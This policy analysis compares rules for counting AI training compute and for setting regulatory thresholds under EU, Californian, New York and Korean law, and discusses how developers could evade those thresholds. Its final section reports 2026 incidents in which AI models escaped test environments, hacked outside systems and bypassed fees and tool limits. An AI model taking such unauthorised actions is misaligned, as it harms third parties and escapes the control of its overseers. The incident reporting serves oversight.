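Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the parameters of the final model, or if it creates inputs for those updates that depend on the model's current state. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the European Commission uses a broader rule, under which developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This rule comes from a recital of the AI Act that names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. For other models the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so one model can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

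| Compute spent on | Erben and colleagues | European Commission, for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces) | Leave out if other developers could reuse the data | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data are public |
| Training the "teacher" in distillation (in which one model learns from another's outputs) | Leave out | Leave out |
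| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scored attempts) | Count | No separate rule; the general rule covers it |
| Training helper models that score attempts | Count if the two models train each other | Leave out |
| Merging models into one set of weights | Count a shared base once and add the separate training of each | Count the training behind all the combined weights |
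| Building a larger model from several finished ones | Count only the most expensive one | Count the training behind all the combined weights |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Operations in different number formats | Count equally | Count equally |
| Minor items | May leave out up to 20 per cent in total | No such allowance |

Synthetic data can produce a large difference between the two totals. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Four trillion of the tokens are synthetic. The company's own larger model, with 200 billion active parameters, wrote them, and the developer kept one token in five. The larger model therefore generated 20 trillion tokens. Generation needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter:

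2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is 6 × 10²⁴ under the study's rule, which is below the EU threshold, and 1.4 × 10²⁵ under the Commission's rule, which is above it.

Erben and colleagues leave the compute used to generate synthetic data out of the total because anyone could reuse the data for another model, and because an auditor can hardly tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. They also want to treat companies that buy such data the same as companies that make their own. These are good practical reasons, but Erben and colleagues concede that the AI Act itself mentions synthetic data generation, so the Commission's rule is closer to the law. The Commission's rule also has a weakness, because if the developer in the example put all the generated text online, the 8 × 10²⁴ operations would drop out of the total even though the model would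 be exactly the same.

Both rules leave out the compute used to train a distillation teacher. A small model can therefore learn from one that took a hundred times as much compute to train and still have a low total. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out what part of the teacher's training the student has inherited. They would count the operations the teacher performs while it guides the student, but a developer often can't calculate even those. For example, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. MiniMax could count the tokens in those exchanges, but it would need to know how many parameters Claude uses to convert them into operations.

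The short formula undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning because it covers only the learning, not the generation of data to learn from. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. The gap is smaller for language models. If a developer trains on every token the model generates, the forward pass that generates each token adds two operations per parameter to the usual six. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generation adds twenty for each token kept.

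The hardware method includes these attempts, but it needs a separate utilisation figure for them because chips run less efficiently when they generate text. Little is known about that figure. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix.

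The rules also differ on whether to count the compute used to train helper models, such as value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going. Developers often train a value function alongside the main model, and each then learns from the other. The study's reasoning implies counting the compute for both, but the European Commission explicitly excludes the training of value functions.

The two rules can differ by a factor of ten for a model built from other models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues would count only the one that used the most compute, for a total of 10²⁵, because joining models mainly pools abilities that already exist. The European Commission's wording gives a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly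 smaller ones, and they recommend changing it if anyone does so. A standard takes years to revise, so its drafters would be safer starting with the sum. They should also specify that compute shared between the models counts only once. Meta, for instance, averaged several versions of Llama saved at the end of the same training run, and the Commission doesn't say how to avoid counting the training those versions share several times.

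A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the count should include only those. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the short formula (6 × parameters × training tokens) to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about 31 times as much and above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission's version of the formula does use the total number of parameters, but the Commission restricts it to dense models, which use every parameter for each token.

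The two documents agree that every operation counts the same, whatever its number format. According to Erben and colleagues, models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in 16-bit and 32-bit formats. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can perform up to twice as many operations per GPU-hour, and the total count rises accordingly.

The study is less consistent about models that use numbers with very few bits, such as BitNet, which replaces multiplications with much simpler steps. It suggests that the 6 in the formula could drop to 0.16, but it gets that figure by comparing the energy used per operation, and saving energy does not reduce the number of operations. Even if every multiplication disappeared, the additions would remain and the coefficient would be about 3. With a coefficient of 0.16, a developer could report about a fortieth of the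 usual total for a run that performs at least half the usual number of operations.

The 20 per cent allowance for minor items also needs care. Erben and colleagues chose it because the two methods differ by about that much from their geometric mean. But measurement errors can raise or lower the total, whereas leaving items out always lowers it. The allowance is also large enough to exclude stages that matter a great deal. DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of R1's compute after pre-training, mainly to improve the model's reasoning. When the Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 405B on Llama, one fine-tuning step raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 with only about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Llama's training compute. Erben and colleagues would let regulators ask for the details of such a step despite its size. A standard could require developers to list every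 stage and give exact figures only for the large ones.

### Experiments outside every model's total

Developers don't count failed experiments towards any model under either rule. The European Commission leaves out compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique. Erben and colleagues regard such work as progress for the field as a whole. Developers run a great many experiments. Some are large, but others are tiny compared with the final run. To choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, Meta trained a series of small models using at most 10²² operations each, less than a three-thousandth of the final total.

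Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

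The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models that each company released about a quarter later. The figures are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to training these models would fall to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's spending figure covers only compute from outside suppliers, so its true share may be lower.

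The OpenAI estimate depends on documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. According to Epoch AI's notes on its method, the documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that this cost was spread over two years, which gives $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. The cost of GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Multiplying Epoch AI's low estimates for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price gives about $130 million, while multiplying its high estimates gives about $1.2 billion.

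The shares are also of spending, not operations, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If OpenAI's other work reached half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6 per cent of spending would correspond to about 17.5 per cent of operations. Besides experiments, the rest of the money paid for basic research, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data, part of which the European Commission would count towards a model's training compute. Even so, final runs used a minority of research compute at all three companies, even though the companies differ greatly in size and location.

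A threshold on individual models can reasonably leave out experiments, because a developer could hardly divide the compute used for a general discovery among all the models that later benefit from it. But a registry or a policy on sharing compute would require a company's total use, and adding up the figures for its models would give far too low a total. The two measures can also move in different directions. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously used about 100 times as much for each new generation.

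A standard could require each organisation to report its total compute for the year as well as the total for each model, and to divide the yearly total into final runs, experiments, data generation and services for users. The standard would need to define these categories. Epoch AI, for example, had to combine OpenAI's "training" and "research" spending because nobody outside the company knows how it separates them.

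### A common accounting method and its margin of error

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has called for compute accounting standards similar to those in financial accounting. Companies can combine records from several banks because accountants follow common principles. Many large AI developers have built their own systems for tracking compute, and cloud companies offer tracking tools to their customers, but the results are not always comparable, even between divisions of one company. CSET wants compute providers to issue usage reports in a common format so that customers can add up their usage across providers. It suggests that NIST, ISO and IEEE start with the practices that large companies already use.

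None of the documents in the previous section gives a method for counting training compute. In 2025 Erben and colleagues still found no standard method that worked across different model designs and training techniques. They built their own guidance on a 2024 document from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so at least some of the leading developers already agree on the basics. The European Commission's guidelines let each developer choose its method, provided it documents its assumptions. The guidelines are not binding on developers, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the AI Act.

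More recent industry proposals focus on other measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports a legal duty for AI developers to report how much AI is speeding up their research. It names compute as one input to research, but its figures are mostly about coding agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity also reflects better algorithms and data.

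Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), welcomes the proposal but raises two problems. Perplexity covers only pre-training, and it depends on the data and on how a developer splits text into tokens. By this measure GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, because most of the progress since then came from later stages of training. Like a capability threshold, perplexity is also measured too late to trigger checks before training. It could supplement a count of operations, but would need a standard test text.

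The European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For Llama, a report of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with that margin would cover 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 4.9 × 10²⁵. This range includes all the results in the Llama table except the two with poor inputs, so a developer with its own records should easily meet this standard. The methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is harder to fit within the margin. If a developer reports the lower of two results that far apart, the higher one falls outside the margin, but both fall inside if it reports their geometric mean.

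The margin is wide partly because developers may have to estimate before training is complete. Afterwards they know how many hours and tokens the training used, so a standard could require a more accurate figure. The gap of 8 per cent for Llama suggests that a 10 per cent margin is achievable for a dense model with ordinary pre-training. Models that depend heavily on reinforcement learning may need a wider margin until developers publish better utilisation figures.

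Drafters should not add the 30 per cent margin to the study's 20 per cent allowance for minor items. A developer that used both in full could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, leave out a fifth, underestimate the rest and report just under 10²⁵. A margin of error also cannot make up for a vague counting rule. In the examples above, the choice of rule changed the total by a factor of 2.3 for synthetic data and 10 for combined models, far more than any careful measurement of Llama did.

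## Setting the threshold and the exemptions

Once a counting rule defines how to measure the compute used in a training run, drafters must decide how much compute triggers duties and whether to count it per model, cluster, customer or company. Existing laws mostly set thresholds per model, between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations. Researchers disagree about how well these thresholds indicate risk.

### Models, clusters, customers and companies

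If a threshold applies to individual models, a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it, and the duties apply to the model that could cause harm. But this kind of threshold misses the experiments and unreleased models that, by Denain and Wu's estimates, use most of a company's research compute.

A threshold on clusters covers machines before anyone trains a model on them. Executive Order 14110 combined the two, with 10²⁶ operations for models and 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters. A cluster of that size, about 100,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. But the cluster of 20,000 H100s from the first example could do so in just under five months, and Erben and colleagues put a typical training run at two to six months. The owner of a cluster a fifth of the reportable size could therefore have trained a reportable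 model. To find every machine capable of a covered run, drafters could derive one threshold from the other:

cluster threshold = model threshold ÷ (utilisation × longest likely run in seconds)

For 10²⁶ operations, 40 per cent utilisation and six months, the result is about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 16,000 H100s.

A customer threshold applies to the total compute one organisation rents. At the same utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours. If a customer split these evenly among four providers, each would see only a quarter of the total, so the customer threshold has to be lower than the model threshold unless providers can compare their records.

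Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, proposed regulating the company rather than the model, based on its spending on AI research and development. This avoids most disputes about which operations belong to which model, and it covers risks that arise inside the company before any model is finished. But companies that spend little can still have capable models. A threshold of $1 billion a year in research compute would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but missed MiniMax, which spent about a seventh of that.

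Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a supermarket chain can have high revenue without training any models, and a new laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. California and New York therefore use revenue only in combination with compute. This exempts small firms from the heavier duties, but also well-funded laboratories that have no product.

### The values now in force

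| Legal source | Threshold | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the European Commission interprets it in its guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and misuse |
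| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| California, SB 53, large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
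| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | Identify, assess and reduce risks across the lifecycle, set up a system for handling safety incidents |

The 10²⁶ figure is still in use, although the executive order that introduced it is no longer in force. An international standard that adopted this figure would match three of these laws, but developers would still need to account for the lower European figures.

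The lowest value in the table, 10²³ operations, is only a guide. A model above it can still fall outside the rules if it does only a narrow range of tasks, and a very general model below it can fall inside them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use 10²³ operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By the short formula from the previous section, a model of that size reaches 10²³ only after about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission originally proposed 10²² and raised the figure after a public consultation.

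Above the higher European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can contest this when it notifies the Commission. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer cannot postpone them by arguing. The Commission can also extend the duties to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

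The European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is meant to capture the most advanced models, which then cost tens of millions of euros to train. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, was just above it. The same amount of computation has since become cheaper. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

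The EU has not changed the figure, despite pressure from several sides. According to Bertuzzi's MLex report *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns of the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. When the Commission proposed its wider package of amendments to the AI Act that November, the industry group CCIA complained that it had left the "outdated" threshold alone (Euronews, 2025).

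The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, an instrument for amending details of existing legislation. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The wider amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July. Their official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), goes straight from changes to Article 50 to changes to Article 56, so Article 51 is unchanged. No delegated act has been reported since.

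### Reasons to raise the threshold and to lower it

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶. They think 10²⁵ covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator lacks the staff to examine them all properly. They would prefer the regulator to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Their forecast of how many models will exceed 10²⁵ operations runs from 25 to 2,007, which is too uncertain to settle the matter. Those are the lowest and highest values across forecasts for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, so part of the spread reflects the passage of a year. The forecasts also keep counting models after they go out of use. A regulator could not plan its staffing around a range whose top is about 80 times its bottom. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold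 in the coming months, which is closer to the low end.

The Commission has so far coped by choosing which companies to question. In October 2026 its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it had sent requests for safety information to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She added that evaluating such models was becoming harder and took time and considerable expertise. A low threshold is workable for a regulator that sets priorities this way, but not for developers, because every company above the threshold has to carry out the duties whether or not the regulator questions it.

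As algorithms improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a model that could help with an attack falls further below a fixed threshold. The threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering every model with that ability, but rise to keep covering only the largest models. Erben and colleagues found that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

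A threshold that tracks a constant level of ability soon differs greatly from one that tracks the largest models. Suppose both started at 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Three years later, the first threshold would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The second would be between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the largest runs had kept growing at the earlier pace. Drafters who have not decided what the threshold is for can therefore set it wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

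Erben and colleagues choose a threshold that follows the largest models, because new abilities appear in them first. They would lower it only as a last resort, since a lower threshold would also cover many old models unless the rule exempted those developed before a certain date. For dangerous abilities that spread to smaller models, they rely on other legal powers, such as designation. They also expect society to adapt, so a model that was dangerous at first may become less so once others use AI to defend against it. This is another reason to let a threshold rise, but only if there is evidence that the defences exist.

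### Keeping the number up to date

A formula can adjust the threshold automatically, for instance by keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Nobody would have to negotiate each change, but a developer planning a run would not know which threshold would apply, and the largest laboratories could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. If a laboratory announced a run of 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶ for everyone, including for that laboratory's own smaller models. The formula also does not account for better algorithms.

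Scheduled reviews are easier to plan around. Erben and colleagues suggest two a year, each considering how many models the threshold covers, what recent models can do and how much efficiency has improved. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, each review would have to set a threshold that still works after the largest runs have doubled in size. They also suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds, so that developers are not surprised by a rule change in the middle of a run. Developers could still time a model's release around a known review date.

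The body of the study leans towards a permanent expert office that can act whenever the evidence changes, while its summary combines such an office with the twice-yearly reviews. Combining them makes sense because a fixed date forces a decision that an office might otherwise put off. In Europe, for example, the Commission can act at any time and most of those lobbying it want a higher threshold, but the figure from 2023 is still in place.

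California's law has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. South Korea set its compute threshold in a decree, which the government can amend without parliament. An international standard would need a similarly easy way to change its threshold, since standards bodies take years to revise a document. The standard could define how to count operations and how to review the threshold, and put the threshold itself in a separate list that a named body updates twice a year.

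### Whether compute measures risk

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, made the first full case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Erben and colleagues, she argues that the link between compute and ability is becoming less predictable, that small models often outperform larger ones, and that neither the 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold has a clear scientific justification. She also argues that regulators who look only at training compute ignore better data and optimisation, and that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date.

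Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the study, had already given the usual reply in a 2024 paper with Leonie Koessler. They accept that compute is a crude measure and want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests and other evidence would then determine which safeguards a model needs, so on this view it doesn't matter much if the filter catches some harmless models. Compute suits this role because developers know it before release, outsiders can check it, and a compute threshold spares companies that could not afford a large training run.

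It matters more if the threshold misses dangerous models. By DeepSeek's own account, its R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well in mathematics and programming as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. R1's base model, V3, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the short formula. If later training took a fifth of the total, as in the estimate above, R1 needed about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. One of the best reasoning models of its time therefore used less than half the compute set by the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of the level that Erben and colleagues recommend.

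R1 is also relevant to a prediction by Erben and colleagues that compute thresholds would fail entirely if companies kept the same base model and improved it greatly with further training that used little compute. They found no sign of this, because total training compute was still growing quickly, but they also report that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. GPT-5 is a later example. It is more capable than GPT-4.5 but had a smaller training run, so a threshold set between the two would have covered only the less capable model.

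Reinforcement learning at scale takes a great deal of compute, and a count that includes every training stage still separates the few companies that can afford such work from everyone else. But the count is a poor guide to which of two large models is more capable.

Computation at the time of use further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A reasoning model can use more operations on a hard question by writing a longer solution, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. The training total does not include these operations, and adding them would hardly change it. If a model the size of R1 wrote 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it would use about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a fifty-millionth of its training compute, yet the user may get a much better answer. Because capability depends partly on how much computation the user devotes to a question, a standard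 that follows the compute filter with capability tests should state how many attempts and tokens the testers must allow.

Small specialised models can fall below even a much lower threshold. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general one, but AlphaFold 2 took less compute than that. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of compute governance and suggest other methods for them, such as measuring capabilities directly.

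Hooker's objection is strong against any rule that uses compute alone to decide which models are dangerous. When Hooker points to capable small models, Erben and colleagues answer that the EU can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. This answer succeeds only if regulators have a working process for designation. But according to LexisNexis, the internal note that made the threshold review a priority listed the criteria for systemic risk among less urgent matters, although it is uncertain whether this means a delay beyond 2026. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would leave more models to designation, so the case for raising it is much weaker if the regulator does not look for dangerous models below it.

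### Small-scale, academic and non-AI computing

As a first safeguard, Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from governance, to protect privacy and avoid burdening people who pose little risk. A threshold on models excludes most of this computing automatically, because a weather simulation doesn't produce an AI model and few university groups can use 7 million H100-hours on a single run.

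Clusters are harder to exempt, because the same chips can run a climate model one week and train a language model the next. Executive Order 14110 counted only capacity for training AI, but almost any large group of modern AI chips has that capacity, whatever its owner does with it. If owners could exempt a cluster by declaring that they use it for science, the declaration would provide little assurance. A standard could instead require owners to report the existence and size of every large cluster, and exempt clusters doing non-AI work from further duties until their use changes.

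An exemption for universities is probably unnecessary at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and a company could exploit it by paying a university to host its training run and then taking over the finished model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited universities to the extent that they did academic research, but if a university transferred all its rights in a model, the recipient took on the Act's duties. A standard with a lower threshold, which would regularly affect universities, could use the same rule.

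The EU's exemption for models under a free and open-source licence ends at 10²⁵ operations. Below that, according to the European Commission, developers do not have to keep technical documentation for authorities or prepare it for other companies, as long as the weights are public and nobody charges for the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The cut-off is reasonable because a developer cannot recall public weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

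Companies that modify someone else's model are mostly exempt too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. According to Slaughter and May, a company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

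For large models the one-third rule gives odd results. A third of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could therefore spend 1.2 × 10²⁵ on further training, more than the threshold for systemic risk, without becoming a provider. A company that did not know Llama's training compute would instead face a fixed limit of about a quarter of that amount. The allowance also grows with the original model, although an effective modification may need very little compute, as the fine-tuning of Tülu 405B showed. Drafters could fix the first problem by applying the lower of the one-third and fixed limits. For powerful modifications that use little compute, they would need a test of the modified model.

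### Ways around a threshold

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to stop training just short of it. A run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations produces practically the same model as one of 1.01 × 10²⁵, but without the EU's heavier duties. A lower tier discourages this. Since European developers must already document compute above 10²³, the AI Office can ask for the figures of a model that ends suspiciously close to the higher threshold and consider designating it for the heavier duties.

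Developers can also avoid a threshold by exploiting how the rule divides up the work. A developer can train a large model, keep it in-house and sell a smaller version made from it. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap because smaller variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger model they came from met the test, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. A company can also split a training run between compute providers, or place its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. California's law addresses the use of subsidiaries by adding up the revenue of affiliated companies. Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in a single data centre, which would have let an owner avoid reporting by dividing a cluster between two sites.

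Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to choose designs that comply on paper but defeat its purpose. Writing a rule for each new technique would soon produce a long annex that was still out of date. Drafters could instead add a general clause that lets a regulator treat separate runs, models or companies as one if they are separate mainly to stay below the threshold. Tax authorities have long used similar clauses. Such clauses lead to disputes over motive, so the standard should list warning signs, such as shared weights, common ownership or a transfer of staff along with the model.

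## Duties before and during a training run

A developer has to reserve chips and set a budget months before it trains a large model, so a compute threshold can trigger duties before a model exists to test. Existing law makes little use of this opportunity. The EU requires developers to report very large training runs, if possible before training starts, but most other duties either apply only around release or depend on rules the developer writes for itself.

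### One run from budget to finished model

Suppose a developer plans to train a language model on 20,000 H100s, the cluster from the earlier examples. Erben and colleagues describe six points at which the developer learns more about how much compute training will use. The last column of the table lists what a standard could require at each point.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Estimate in this example (FLOP) | What a standard could ask for |
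|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Available chips, rough design and size | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ | The name of the person responsible for the run |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, approximate parameters and data, draft training plan | 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ | A first risk assessment and a security plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and settings, results from small models | 7.3 × 10²⁵ to 8.9 × 10²⁵ | A forecast of capabilities |
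| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | Formal notice and a signed decision to proceed |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual speed and utilisation | 8.1 × 10²⁵, with a better finishing date | Running records and tests at set points |
| Completion | Usually 2 to 6 months later | Final compute | Exact count | The final count, full tests and a comparison with the forecast |

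The final plan is for 500 billion active parameters and 27 trillion training tokens. By the short formula, training takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or nearly four months at 40 per cent utilisation. The first range assumes two to six months at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation. The second assumes 400 to 600 billion parameters and 20 to 30 trillion tokens, and the third assumes a remaining error of 10 per cent.

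The uncertainty at the first point, which Erben and colleagues call very high, matters only near a threshold. Even the lowest estimate for this run is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a developer that intends to use the whole cluster for one model knows up to a year ahead that the EU's duties will apply. But it has to wait for the scaling experiments to learn whether pre-training will stay below the 10²⁶ operations in the American state laws. A standard could therefore require early notice from developers whose lowest estimate exceeds the threshold, and let others wait until they commit the chips.

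Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues think the developer knows this at the resource commitment stage, but they give three different times for that stage. They place it days to two weeks before training in their table of the six points, one to three weeks before in their summary, and three to four weeks before in the summary's recommendation.

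If a developer has two weeks to report a training run from the day it learns that the run must be reported, the notice may arrive after training has begun. A developer that learns this one week before the start can lawfully report a week after it, while one that learns four weeks before must report at least two weeks before the start. Drafters could avoid the problem by counting back from the start of the run, for example with "The developer shall give notice at least 14 days before the main training run begins." An auditor can find the start date in the cluster's logs but can hardly establish when a company learned something.

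How much warning a regulator needs depends on what it plans to do. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to prepare its own tests. For that purpose, even notice on the first day of a four-month training run is early enough. The regulator needs earlier notice only if it can object before training starts.

The notice can be short. The European Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer calculated it. Erben and colleagues would add the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timetable with milestones. A regulator could use these details to recalculate the total. They also recommend a second, fuller submission after training and a third when the model is final.

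Neither version reveals much about danger, and Erben and colleagues concede that a notice before training may have limited value for assessing risk. The notice gives the regulator time to find testers and provides a plan to compare with the finished model. To decide whether a run was too dangerous to start, a regulator would need to know more than its size.

Some developers may also switch from separate training runs to updating one model continuously, which leaves no clear start from which to count. For such cases, Erben and colleagues would tie the notice to the moment a developer commits to a programme it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. Under the Commission's guidelines, all the developer's later work on a model counts as part of the same model, and developers should keep monitoring the total.

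Even when a training run has a clear start, later training can push it over a threshold. If the developer in the example run uses 25% more compute for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations and crosses the American threshold after pre-training has ended. California's SB 53 counts later training too, and it covers developers that have used that much compute or intend to. An international standard could do the same, and require a new notice each time the total doubles.

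### Harm during testing and internal use

The argument for duties before release used to depend mainly on the threat of stolen weights and on accidents that had not happened yet. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that disclosure and describes similar cases at Anthropic. One OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

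Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic used one of the models involved only for internal research. A fourth case, from January, was found in August in transcripts that the first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

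According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same evaluation partner had built all four tests. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as severe.

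Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts the milder actions it found into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or fee requirement to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

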